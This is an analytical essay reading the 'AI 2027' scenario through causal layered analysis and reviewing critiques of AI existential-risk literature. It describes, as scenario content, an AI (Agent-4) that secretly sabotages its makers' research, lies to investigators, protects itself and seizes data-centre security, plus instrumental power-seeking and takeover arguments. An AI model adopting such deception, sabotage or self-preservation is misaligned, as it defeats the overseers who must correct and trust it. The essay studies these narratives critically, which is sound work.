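At a 1993 workshop in Thailand, participants used the levels to discuss Bangkok's traffic. At the headline level, the problem was congestion and pollution, and the answer was to hire transport consultants. At the level of causes, the problem was too few roads, and the answer was to build more. Looking for deeper causes, the participants blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth and an outlook from colonial times, in which the city is superior and rural people are idiots. People with that outlook will keep moving to Bangkok however many roads it has. The participants now wanted to spread economic activity around the country so that people could stay where they were, and to find new metaphors for what it means to be Thai.

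These answers are compatible, since a city with a less centralised economy still needs roads. An analyst is supposed to go down through the levels and then come back up. Inayatullah warns that people who skip the return end up with better categories but not wiser policies.

The layered reading of *AI 2027* below is an interpretation, as any such reading would be. The scenario's writers might reject parts of it, and another reader could choose different passages.

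### Litany: the year in the title

Inayatullah describes the litany as the official, public account of an issue. It consists of trends and problems, often exaggerated and often politically useful, which the news media present as unconnected. People rarely question it, and they tend to feel helpless, give up, or ask why somebody else doesn't do something. Futurists who work at this level can become fearmongers announcing that the end is near, although he grants that people who believe such a warning may act in time to prevent it.

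The litany of *AI 2027* begins with the year in its title. Kokotajlo and colleagues open every chapter with a small chart of the state of the world, and the number that drives their plot is a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 in August and 50 in September.

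The litany in AI 2027 is better than most because the scenario explains where its numbers come from and readers have checked many of them. Fewer readers question the choice of what to count. The multiplier measures the speed of AI research, but AI 2027 keeps no comparable count of how many people outside OpenBrain can examine its models, though the plot depends on that too.

A reader who stays at this level will mainly ask whether 2027 is the right year. Readers who decide it's wrong may relax, and those who decide it's right may want the government to do something. The public in the story reacts in much the same way. After the *New York Times* reports on Agent-4, some people want to shut AI down, some want to race faster, and others want the government to save them. In the slowdown ending, Congress responds with a few payments to displaced workers.

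### Systemic causes: competition, computing power and secrecy

At the second level, people look for the causes behind the numbers. *Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 2017) gives the example of medical errors, which contribute to more than 100,000 deaths a year in the United States. People who stop at that number give particular doctors more training, while those who look for causes try to change long working hours, badly designed hospitals and poor communication.

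Most of *AI 2027* is at this level, which is also the scenario's greatest strength. OpenBrain competes with both DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, and American rivals, so any pause would shrink its lead. Computing power limits everyone. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but together they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they have to wait for chips to run experiments. Secrecy means that very few people could spot a mistake. In January 2027 about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do, and only about ten of those staff work on alignment.

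These causes strengthen one another. China's shortage of chips gives it a reason to steal models, the theft gives OpenBrain a reason to be more secretive, and secrecy leaves a handful of researchers to judge whether Agent-4 is lying. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with British government testers before deployment, but it counted only public release as deployment, so the testers saw nothing. In the slowdown ending, the company brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about their past work and catch them telling contradictory lies.

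The story's solutions, such as the merger of the leading American companies and the Oversight Committee that votes on Agent-4, are partnerships, as Inayatullah would expect at this level. He also says that analysts at this level question the data but accept the frame. The story's American officials fit this description, since they consider nationalisation, sabotage, export controls and a treaty but judge each by its effect on America's lead over China.

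### Worldview: superior minds and two great powers

At the third level, worldview, an analyst looks for assumptions that would remain if the actors changed. Inayatullah's example is the United Nations. People looking for causes say that it needs more money and power. An analyst looking at worldview notices that only states can join, not cultures, charities or individuals, which would still be true under a new Secretary-General.

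The deepest assumption in *AI 2027* is that intelligence is the decisive resource for every task. Safer-4, the superintelligence of the slowdown ending, is much better than Einstein at physics and much better than Bismarck at politics. The comparison with Bismarck is more doubtful, because it treats politics as a problem that a cleverer mind will solve better. Someone who sees politics as a conflict between people who want different things might doubt that good advice can end it. When Safer-4 negotiates with its Chinese counterpart, Kokotajlo and colleagues contrast the AIs' efficiency with human negotiators "weighed down by emotion and historical baggage", though many diplomats see that baggage as the subject of the negotiation.

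The scenario's other large assumption is that the politics of AI consists mainly of rivalry between two states. On the scenario's website, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting World War 3, and say it is valuable in the way that the American military's war games about Taiwan are. After a leak in October 2027, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but the summits achieve nothing. By February 2028 the Middle East, Africa and South America are watching "uneasily, recognizing their growing irrelevance in global affairs". Taiwan makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, but in the story it makes no decisions and appears as a place that China might blockade or invade.

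Leaders on both sides share these assumptions. In August 2027 Chinese officials reach much the same conclusions as American ones, including that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". A different president or General Secretary would probably get the same advice, which is the kind of structure Inayatullah looks for at this level.

AI 2027 does not endorse everything its characters think. China twice seeks an agreement, and in the race ending the Americans refuse with the line "Why stop when we are winning?", shortly before everything goes wrong. The scenario clearly presents that refusal as a disaster. The slowdown ending is harder to excuse. The president again chooses to defeat China rather than compromise, and the gamble succeeds, producing a world government that carries the name of the United Nations but is under "obvious US control".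 AI 2027 says that this ending is not a recommendation, but it is the more hopeful of the two futures on offer, and in it the rest of the world gets peace and prosperity without having had much say.

### Myth: the race and the creature

The fourth level, myth, consists of stories and images that people feel before they reason about them. *Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science*, a blog post from the University of Turku, points out that calling something a myth in this method does not mean it is untrue or even groundless.

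The most obvious myth in *AI 2027* is the race. A race has a finish line and a winner, and a runner who stops to check the route loses. Superintelligence is the finish line in this scenario, so a two-month lead can seem worth risking everything for. But companies can compete without a finish line or a final winner, as airlines have for decades.

The story of a creature that turns on its makers is much older. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a scientist secretly makes a living being and loses control of it. In *AI 2027*, the creature also makes a creature of its own and, like its makers, has to work out how to pass on its values. A footnote compares Agent-4 to an adult who has lost the faith of a religious upbringing, and Agent-5 to that adult's child, who never had that faith.

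The two myths have conflicting lessons. Runners in a race should hurry, but Frankenstein's mistake was to make something he did not understand. In the vote over Agent-4, six committee members effectively follow one myth and four follow the other. This conflict may be why readers remember the vote.

Another footnote contains a third myth, which connects the endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, in which Lewis imagined a generation of "conditioners" who could shape all their descendants as they pleased. They identify the conditioners as Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and as the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. So in both endings somebody shapes everyone who comes afterwards, though who does so differs. Saffron Huang's complaint that the story made the future feel inevitable seems to fit the level of myth better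 than the level of dates and numbers.

AI 2027 also gives the AI safety community a part, that of Cassandra, the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed. In the race ending, its members become "the butt of jokes" because the disasters they predicted have not happened, and then everyone dies. This story is dangerous for forecasters to like because each year without a disaster adds to the prophet's tragedy and never counts as evidence against the prophecy.

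### Five further questions

Besides the four levels, Inayatullah offers five concepts from poststructuralism, a body of philosophy about how language and power shape what people accept as true. Each comes with questions to ask about a text.

*Deconstruction* means taking the text apart to see whom it favours and whom it silences. In *AI 2027*, about 250 people know the truth in January 2027, ten vote on Agent-4 in October, and a committee of ten to twenty controls the most powerful AIs by November. The public appears mostly as percentages, such as the 10% of Americans who count an AI as a close friend and OpenBrain's net approval of −35%. The public's mood is something for leaders to manage, even in the hopeful ending, where the public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

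*Genealogy* is the history of how a way of talking became normal. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that people had long used "AI arms race" as a sort of metaphor, and that by August 2027 officials mean it literally. They also write of an "AI gap" with China, which recalls the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead of America in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and by late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. In the story, spies let each side know the other's position to within a month or two. Real governments may have worse information, and a mistaken belief that the rival is close would produce the same pressure to continue as a correct one.

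Inayatullah creates *distance* by asking which scenarios make the present look strange. In a future where companies need permission even to run a powerful AI, as drug companies today need permission to test a new medicine on people, a historian would find OpenBrain's promise to the British testers very odd, because the company's most dangerous system spends months running its research and guarding its network, and none of this counts as deployment. Readers used to thinking that risk begins on launch day could easily miss this.

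The next concept, *alternative pasts and futures*, concerns which history a text treats as relevant. *AI 2027* draws on the Cold War and its nuclear treaties, and it uses Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztecs with the help of their local enemies, as a precedent for rogue AI. Biological weapons would be a less familiar precedent. In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's offensive programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union then cheated on an enormous scale for about two decades, which was dangerous but did not win it the Cold War. This history does not directly help either side of the AI debate, but it raises a question that talk of an arms race hides, which is whether cheating gives a rival a decisive advantage or only a dangerous one.

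The last concept, *reordering knowledge*, means questioning the categories themselves. Inayatullah's example is the rights of robots, which he began to study in the 1980s as a young researcher for Hawaii's courts. People in *AI 2027* treat Agent-4 as an employee and then as a suspect, but never as a party they could make an agreement with, even though AIs bargain with each other in both endings. Nobody at OpenBrain offers Agent-4 anything in return for revealing its aims, though AI safety researchers have proposed such deals for real systems. An offer would at least have been worth considering, even though Agent-4 might well refuse or lie. It wants things, it faces some risk of discovery, and in September 2027 it cannot yet be sure of winning.

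### Rebuilding the story

So far the method has mostly produced criticism. In the second half, the analyst chooses a different metaphor and worldview, then works back up to new causes and a new headline.

In *Love, Power, and Spirit*, Milojević and Inayatullah (2026) apply causal layered analysis to AI in general, without discussing *AI 2027*. Their account of the present includes the metaphors "surveillance monster" and "bureaucratic assistant", a worldview of linear progress in which AI is a neutral tool, an economy that concentrates wealth at the centre, and headlines about data extraction and insecure work. For a transformed future, their metaphors are AI as a "partner in evolution" and society as a mycelium, the network of fungal threads that connects the trees of a forest. From these they derive respect for many ways of knowing, a digital commons run by communities, and AI tutors for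 everyone.

Milojević and Inayatullah's alternative is useful because it describes a network in which many groups hold power and none is ahead. But it has little to offer someone facing Agent-4, which secretly sabotages its makers' research and so is not a partner. They worry about exclusion and domination by people, and give almost no attention to loss of control to AI. Anyone who thinks that danger is real needs a metaphor that includes it.

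One candidate is a dike. In parts of the medieval Netherlands, each landowner had to maintain a stretch of the dike, and local officials inspected everyone's work, because a breach on one farm flooded all of them. If we imagine AI developers as neighbours behind a dike, the four levels change:

| Level | *AI 2027* | Rebuilt story |
|---|---|---|
| Myth or metaphor | A race between makers whose creature turns on them | Neighbours who share a dike |
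| Worldview | The best AI decides the outcome, and two states matter | Everyone is about as safe as the weakest stretch, and everyone behind the dike has a say |
| Systemic causes | Competition, computing power, secrecy | Warnings that don't reach other developers, uneven ability to test, no inspection of models in internal use |
| Litany | How many months ahead is OpenBrain? | How many days pass before every developer hears of a fault? |

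In the original scenario, the result of the random-noise test in September 2027 goes into an internal memo, which somebody leaks. Under the new assumptions, OpenBrain has to send the result and the test to every developer of similar systems, including DeepCent, within days.

The early warning could matter a great deal. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats don't offer China a set of tests until June 2028. The Chinese run them and find nothing wrong, quite possibly because their own misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, already controls security in their data centres. Nine months earlier, Chinese engineers might still have been able to trust the computers running the tests.

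Other actions become possible once more countries have a say. Taiwan makes the chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The two governments could block sales to any developer that doesn't admit inspectors. In *AI 2027* only Washington and Beijing make plans about chips. The states that demanded a pause at the summits could do more than protest by supplying the inspectors.

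Inayatullah's 2017 guide includes questions for checking a strategy of this kind, such as whether it changes incentives and fines, and whether it has its own new litany. The dike does reasonably well on the litany, because people can measure how many days a warning takes to arrive. It does worse on incentives. A developer that reports a fault gives its rivals a reason to attack it, so the rule would need a penalty for concealment that is worse than the embarrassment of reporting.

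The flood metaphor also fails because no farmer gains from a flood, while a government that trusts its own AI may gain a lot from being first. The American officials in the story could object that sharing research on how to read an AI's thoughts would help China build stronger AI. They would have a point, since Agent-4 creates Agent-5 by learning to understand its own mind. The rebuilt story is persuasive only to the extent that both governments fear misaligned AI more than they fear each other.

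People could have come up with some of this without knowing CLA. Inspection by rivals, for example, is already central to *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this example, CLA itself contributed only the ideas of telling the rival about a fault as soon as anyone finds one and treating chip-making countries as actors instead of territory.

### Are the lower levels really deeper?

One problem with the table above is that analysts can place the same item at several levels. China's two-month lag is a number, a cause of the committee's decision, a sign of how both governments see the world, and part of the story of a race. Inayatullah replies that arguing about placement defeats the purpose, since the levels are meant to prompt new thinking. That answer is a good one for a workshop but less satisfactory in research, where a claim to have found a text's deepest assumption means little if the analyst could as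 easily have placed it one level higher. It seems better to judge an assumption by what changes when people drop it, and to treat its level as a rough label.

Riedy, in *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis*, makes a more fundamental criticism. He compares CLA with integral theory, the philosopher Ken Wilber's attempt to combine different ways of knowing. Wilber divides reality in two ways, into individual and collective and into exterior and interior, which gives four quadrants:

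- what individuals do, seen from outside
- how systems work, seen from outside
- what individuals feel and value, seen from inside
- what groups share, such as worldviews, symbols and stories, seen from inside

In this scheme, the litany and systemic causes mostly concern the two exterior quadrants, while worldview and myth both belong to shared culture. An analyst who moves from causes to worldview is therefore looking at something different, but not necessarily deeper. Riedy adds that analysis of culture can also be superficial. For climate change, he would give equal weight to emissions trends, low-carbon technology, people's values about using energy, and the ways of talking that resist action.

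*AI 2027* supports his doubts. If everyone in the story stopped thinking of AI as a race, but OpenBrain still had a Chinese rival two months behind it and a government that feared that rival's weapons, much of the pressure to continue would remain. If people kept the metaphor but had no rivals, the pressure would nearly vanish. In this story, competition appears to be a stronger cause than the myth, though Inayatullah's guide describes each lower level as revealing a deeper cause.

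A defender of CLA could say that the myth matters in another way, by affecting which remedies leaders take seriously. When China offers large concessions for a pause in November 2027, the president could accept, but he doesn't, partly because of the metaphor of winning. This seems right, and it means that myths can matter at particular moments without underlying everything else. Riedy himself suggests that overemphasising culture may be necessary for a while, since Western analysts tend to neglect it. AI risk scenarios are a fair example of this neglect, as they contain far more about chips than about metaphors.

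Riedy also notes that CLA almost leaves out individuals, which he thinks matters when one powerful person can decide the outcome. In *AI 2027*, six committee members vote to continue in one ending and six vote to slow down in the other, so whether humanity survives depends on two people's votes. A layered reading can explain why the committee split but not why those two voted differently, which a biographer or psychologist might explain better.

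### How to choose between readings

Two careful analysts can find different myths in *AI 2027*. One may see Frankenstein, and the other the building of the atomic bomb. In Inayatullah's workshops in Asia and the Pacific, some participants pictured the future as a car with a blindfolded driver, an image that would also fit OpenBrain's managers in the summer of 2027. This variety helps a workshop, since participants learn how differently their colleagues see the problem. But anyone making a claim about the text has to show which passages support one myth over another, and CLA has no rule for that.

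CLA also has no rule for choosing a better worldview. Riedy regards this as a weakness and proposes to borrow a rule from integral theory, which ranks perspectives by how developed they are and how many people they include. Ranking by inclusion has some appeal, and would count against a story in which most of the world just watches. Ranking by development is much more troubling. Riedy suggests that some participants who find CLA frustrating may not yet have developed the ability to reflect on their own worldview. But a safety researcher might reject a reading of *AI 2027* simply because she has good evidence that AIs like Agent-4 are likely. If CLA's users treat her disagreement as immaturity, they can dismiss any objection to the method in the same way.

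Philosophers of science have faced similar problems for longer. In the Journal of Futures Studies (2022), Veli Virmajoki of the Finland Futures Research Centre compares the levels of CLA with debates about how science develops. He points out that famous theories often began with something like a myth. Karl Popper was dissatisfied with psychoanalysis, which seemed able to explain any behaviour. He came to believe in taking intellectual risks, and built this into a theory in which scientists try to refute their ideas. This story does not show whether the theory is right. Virmajoki advises staying faithful to what such a story may have captured while keeping some distance from it.

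Likewise, the resemblance of *AI 2027* to *Frankenstein* does not refute it. A myth can lead someone to look for a danger that turns out to be real, and the noise test on real models will give better evidence about hidden sabotage than any comparison with Mary Shelley's novel. People who dismiss AI risk as a retelling of old stories overlook this, while some admirers make the opposite mistake of thinking the scenario likely because the story is powerful.

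Virmajoki also describes how evidence about causes can count for or against a worldview. The physicist Max Planck said that new scientific truths win because their opponents die. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after an eminent life scientist died, people who had never worked with that scientist, often from outside the field, published more in it. This gives some support to Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists do not simply follow the evidence from one theory to the next.

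AI researchers could test the worldview of *AI 2027* in a similar way. METR's finding that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic supports the part about intelligence accelerating research, but it isn't evidence that a lead of a few months turns into power over other countries. Evidence for that would have to come from armies, ministries and firms, such as how long they take to put a new model to use and how much they gain before their rivals catch up.

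*Duck, You Sucker!* raises a difficulty without settling it. Explanations of particular events may be evidence for a worldview, but an analyst may need the worldview before being able to explain anything. Someone who believes that intelligence is decisive will count chips, while someone who believes that institutions are decisive will count the firms that have adopted AI, and each will find plenty of support. Historians have the same trouble, since, as Virmajoki notes, philosophers can pick the cases that suit their theory. The nuclear and biological examples above show how easily this happens. The best protection is probably for both sides to agree on what to measure before anyone looks at the results.

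### What the method adds to close reading

A good literary critic could have found the race, Frankenstein and the Cold War in *AI 2027* without CLA, but would probably have stopped there. CLA also requires the analyst to say who could act at each level, and then to work back up to a changed policy and a changed headline. The early warning to DeepCent came from this second half of the method, and an analyst who skips it has only done a close reading.

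Groups can also use the method as a game, which a solitary reader can't do. One table of players writes the headline, another explains the system behind it, a third speaks for different people with a stake in the issue, including future generations, and the last looks for metaphors. Inayatullah describes a game in which the players were officially developing a policy to let civil servants work from home. As they played, it emerged that those speaking for the system and the ministry thought workers were lazy. Nobody had stated this belief in the official plans, and a policy written by people who held it would probably have failed.

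A group could play *AI 2027* like this, with one person speaking for Taiwan and another for the two committee members whose votes decide the ending. The choice of players would matter. Inayatullah's least satisfying session was with senior managers at an Australian university discussing cuts in government funding. He could hardly get them to think outside the language of jobs and administration, because everyone's job depended on it. Employees of AI companies might have the same difficulty thinking outside the idea of a race, and so might people whose careers depend on warning about it.

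Inayatullah accepts that CLA also belongs to a worldview, one that favors many perspectives over single answers. Its users should therefore expect it to be better at raising questions than at answering them. They are also limited by what they already know. Virmajoki reports a similar problem among historians who imagine how science might have gone differently, because they have to use present-day science to work out what would have happened, and so the present shapes their alternatives. The dike story has the same weakness, since it keeps AI 2027's OpenBrain, DeepCent and Agent-4, and even the month of its crisis.

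A fairly small experiment could show whether the extra effort is worthwhile. One group would discuss *AI 2027* freely for half a day, and another would spend the same time on a layered reading and reconstruction. Both would write the before-and-after lists of options. If the second group added no more options than the first, or added only options that nobody could carry out, free discussion would be the better use of the time.

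## The worldviews in AI risk scenarios, and when they matter

A layered reading covers only one text, and *AI 2027* may not be typical. Other researchers have looked for shared assumptions across the wider literature on AI, often using the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries. The science scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. Unlike a worldview, which one person can hold, an imaginary needs a group that shares it, institutions that support it and people who keep presenting it in public.

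*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the concept to essays by the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, writes that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". This looks like a prediction, but it also presents whoever builds that future as acting for humanity rather than for a company.

AI risk scenarios fit the definition less well, since nobody wants the future in the race ending. But a warning usually implies some better future, and the AI Futures Project eventually described its own in Plan A. It seems fairest to treat a scenario as one product of an imaginary, alongside the institutes, prizes and careers that also sustain it.

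### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare one text from each of three camps. For people who worry about existential risk, they chose "The Problem" by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. For accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, they chose the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen. For critical scholars, who study the harm that AI already does, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They read each text on four dimensions:

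| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Growth and abundance without limit | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may refuse it |
| Social order | Whoever controls AI gains briefly, then everyone loses | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share the work and the credit |
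| Science and technology | Dangerous once AI does the science | The answer to every material problem | Political, and not always the answer |
| What people can do | Build a global "off switch" | Let markets work | Organise from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three texts presents the future as settled unless people adopt the remedy it proposes, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. MIRI's text, for example, presents only two options, a worldwide halt or extinction.

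Calling this determinism seems partly wrong. MIRI's claim is conditional, like an engineer's warning that a bridge will fall unless someone repairs it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in the European Union's risk categories, America's thresholds for computing power, Russia's light regulation and China's industrial planning, which makes the label too broad to explain much about any of these policies. The more convincing part of the criticism is that each text offers only one remedy.

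The evidence is also thin. Three texts cannot represent three movements, and MIRI is among the gloomiest groups in the AI safety community. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Someone would have to study officials to show that a text narrows policy, for instance by comparing the options in their drafts before and after they read the text.

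### Eighty-one papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read far more. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". From the 233 results, they removed 45 duplicates, 78 papers after checking the abstracts and 29 after reading the full texts, mostly because existential risk from AI was not the main subject. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers, all peer-reviewed and in English.

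Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, through the Turing test, games such as chess and Go, or benchmarks. A "considerable proportion" also define dangerous AI by consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states. In one paper, AI develops motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that such papers assume AI will reach these states but don't explain how.

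They also found that almost all the papers assume AI will keep improving, without discussing what its development depends on, such as chips, investment, ownership and politics. In one of the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway improvement unlikely. Another compares superintelligence to the corporate market, which it describes as a machine that people have already built with the single goal of earning a return on capital.

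Bareis and colleagues rarely give counts, so a reader can't tell whether "a considerable proportion" means twenty papers or fifty. A larger problem is that they limited their sample to peer-reviewed work, expecting its arguments to be better, even though they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their sample therefore leaves out the forum posts in which Christiano and Critch told their stories. It also leaves out *AI 2027*, which came out six months after the search.

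These omissions matter most for the finding about consciousness. Agent-4 turns against its makers because of how they trained it, and the plot would work equally well if it had no inner life. Among newer academic papers, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that misaligned AI must be conscious to be a threat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that the risk requires neither consciousness nor hostility, and lists weak oversight, competition and dependence on AI among the possible causes. The human-like descriptions that Bareis and colleagues found seem to be a weakness of part of the academic literature more than of the community's best-known stories.

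The finding about missing social conditions applies only partly to *AI 2027*. Bareis and colleagues complain that no paper starts from the struggle over chips, but *AI 2027* starts its account of China there. Its treatment of the public is weaker, as the layered reading showed.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that AI catastrophes are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. Their review of how papers argue can show that the published arguments are weak, but it can't support this conclusion, because a badly argued claim may still be true. To show that loss of control is implausible, they would have to argue about the obstacles themselves, as Thorstad does.

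### Disasters without a culprit

Most of the literature that Bareis and colleagues describe portrays AI as an autonomous agent that competes with people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that they clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The second view is similar to the one in that literature.

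Critch's stories fit neither view. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he looks for processes that continue no matter who performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one friend away.

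Critch's story about war applies this to weapons. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, officers have public orders to retaliate if their system reports an attack. One day a system malfunctions, and in both versions everyone dies. A reader looking for the faulty agent would call for better detectors. Critch agrees that these would help, but he also blames the practice of deterring huge threats with huge threats, which both versions share.

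Nobody in this story lies or schemes, so the tests that expose Agent-4 in the slowdown ending would find nothing. In the comments, Critch gave at least a 10% chance to competing cultures giving up control of their technology step by step this century until humanity died out, and at most about 3% to a single takeover of the world.

The AI safety community therefore has more than one worldview, though some have more influence than others. Critch wrote in a 2021 post that hardly any technical researchers worked on both existential risk and processes of this kind. One later reviewer called the post among the most important ever written on AI doom and had made everyone they mentored study it. Another thought it was well written but a distraction, arguing that the biggest problems concern agents.

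### From worldview to usefulness

Critics often argue that a scenario is less useful than it looks because it expresses a worldview, and every worldview is partial.

The two premises are true of every scenario, including Shell's and the British government's, so they can't show that one scenario is worse than another. They are also true of maps. The London Underground map leaves out streets and distorts distances, which makes it better for changing trains but worse for walking.

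The argument that scenarios are less useful because they are partial needs a further premise about what the reader is trying to do. An assumption harms a given use if it is doubtful, the reader doesn't notice it, and dropping it would change the reader's conclusions. *AI 2027* views Taiwan as territory, which does little harm to someone using the scenario to think about when AI will automate coding, but a lot to someone using it to plan export controls.

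Some critics criticize the ideas by pointing to where they came from. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attacks the study of existential risk partly on its merits. He says that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure how close AI is to superintelligence, and that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise. But he also observes that most scholars in the field are white men from wealthy countries, that many technologists share a taste for science fiction, and that a prominent effective altruist, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud.

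Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. *AI 2027*'s resemblance to *Frankenstein* doesn't refute it, and Bankman-Fried's crimes have no bearing on whether training can produce a deceptive AI.

Origins do matter when a reader can't check a claim and has to rely on the person making it. Suppose a reader gives a danger a 10% chance, and then an expert says it is real. If the expert would say so 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the reader should go up to 25%. If the reader then learns that the expert's background would have led them to say so 90% of the time either way, the announcement is not evidence, and the reader should go back to 10%. Going down to zero would be the fallacy, because the announcement isn't evidence against the danger either.

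If people with similar lives write all the scenarios, each scenario could be sound and the collection could still miss futures that other people would think of. Grba's point about demographics is therefore a weak objection to any particular claim about AI, but a fairly strong one to presenting a list of scenarios as complete.

### The same assumption in three uses

*Prediction.* A hidden assumption can bias a forecast by leaving out a whole route to the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* splits the total risk into two parts:

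P(E) = p(1 − q) + r

If p is the chance of a catastrophe, q is the chance that humanity recovers from one, and r is the chance that people permanently lose control of their future without one, the total risk is p(1 − q) + r. With p at 10%, q at 50% and r at 4%, the total is 9%. A forecaster who pictures only sudden takeovers will leave out r and get 5%, and may never notice the omission because every step of the calculation is correct.

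The bias can also go the other way. One reviewer who admired Critch's post noticed that nearly all its stories depend on an efficient economy, in which firms always adopt the fastest method. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. In the comments, Christiano doubted that competition would work fast enough. Suppose most owners save 99% of their income, while careful ones save 95% and spend the rest on human needs. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the careful owners' share will be 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of what it was. Christiano said it would fall by about half, which is a little too much, but either way the careful owners survive. Critch replied that ignoring human values would bring a bigger advantage early on, when AI was taking off. Whether his stories end in extinction depends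 heavily on the size of that advantage, which nobody has measured.

*Shared understanding.* An unstated assumption saves time for people who share it. Many AI safety researchers take "instrumental convergence" for granted, the idea that advanced AIs will pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. They need no explanation when Agent-4 protects itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* found that only 21% of its 111 experts, or about 23 people, had heard of the term. The rest could easily take Agent-4's behaviour for a plot device and reject the story without identifying the claim they disagree with. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

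Insiders can also misunderstand one another. Critch imagined automated managers that keep their boards satisfied from day to day while competition slowly forces them away from what the boards really want. He considered these AIs highly but imperfectly aligned, while Christiano considered them a central example of misalignment. It took them a long exchange to discover that Critch was using "aligned" as a matter of degree and Christiano was using it as a yes-or-no question. Afterwards they still disagreed about which kind of research would help most.

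*Widening options.* Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that even gradual scenarios leave out possible futures. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' "Gradual Disempowerment" and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. In both, he says, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which can stall or reverse a trend. Readers of these scenarios would therefore not learn to ask who might resist, or what would help them.

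Critch's stories are a partial exception. In the version where the banks adapt, people ask governments to shut the automated companies down, but governments find that they could only do it through a civil war. The opposition's failure, which takes one sentence, may be realistic, but the story skips the earlier years, when opposition would have been easier. A writer who accepted Jedlička's criticism could start in those years, with a union or a regulator that acts while people still run most companies.

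Oldenburg and Papyshev count both omitting an option and arguing against it as narrowing, but omission does more damage because nobody is prompted to defend an option that never comes up. When MIRI argues that measures weaker than a halt would fail, readers can examine its reasons and disagree.

### The critics' assumptions

The critics have worldviews too, and the same test applies to them.

Grba sees no reason to think that software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require that. An AI could seek power as a means to another goal, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources and almost impossible to reach after someone switches the AI off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the same point about shutdown. Grba assumes that a machine would seek power only if it wanted power for its own sake. This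 assumption changes his conclusion, and readers who share it will not notice it.

Bareis and colleagues assume that attention to one future inevitably takes attention away from other problems. A review of papers can't test this claim about readers and politicians. They also treat talk of superintelligence as one agenda, and write that Andreessen's ties to the American vice president helped move existential risk to the centre of policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who analysed Andreessen's manifesto, found that he regards concern about existential risk as harmful. An official who merged Andreessen's camp with the people worried about existential risk could not explain why the first wants no regulation at all and the second wants a halt.

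Thorstad's view, which Bareis and colleagues treat as a model of caution, includes the prediction that progress should slow down if research gets harder faster than AI can help with it. METR's assessment of Anthropic counts against a slowdown so far. It doesn't refute his argument that physical limits will matter eventually, but that could happen after the events that worry the AI safety community.

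Jedlička's expectation of resistance depends on there being enough time for it to form. Movements against earlier technologies had years or decades. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes only seven months after the arrival of an AI that codes better than any human. The two sides could both be right about how societies behave and still disagree about how long this one will have to respond.

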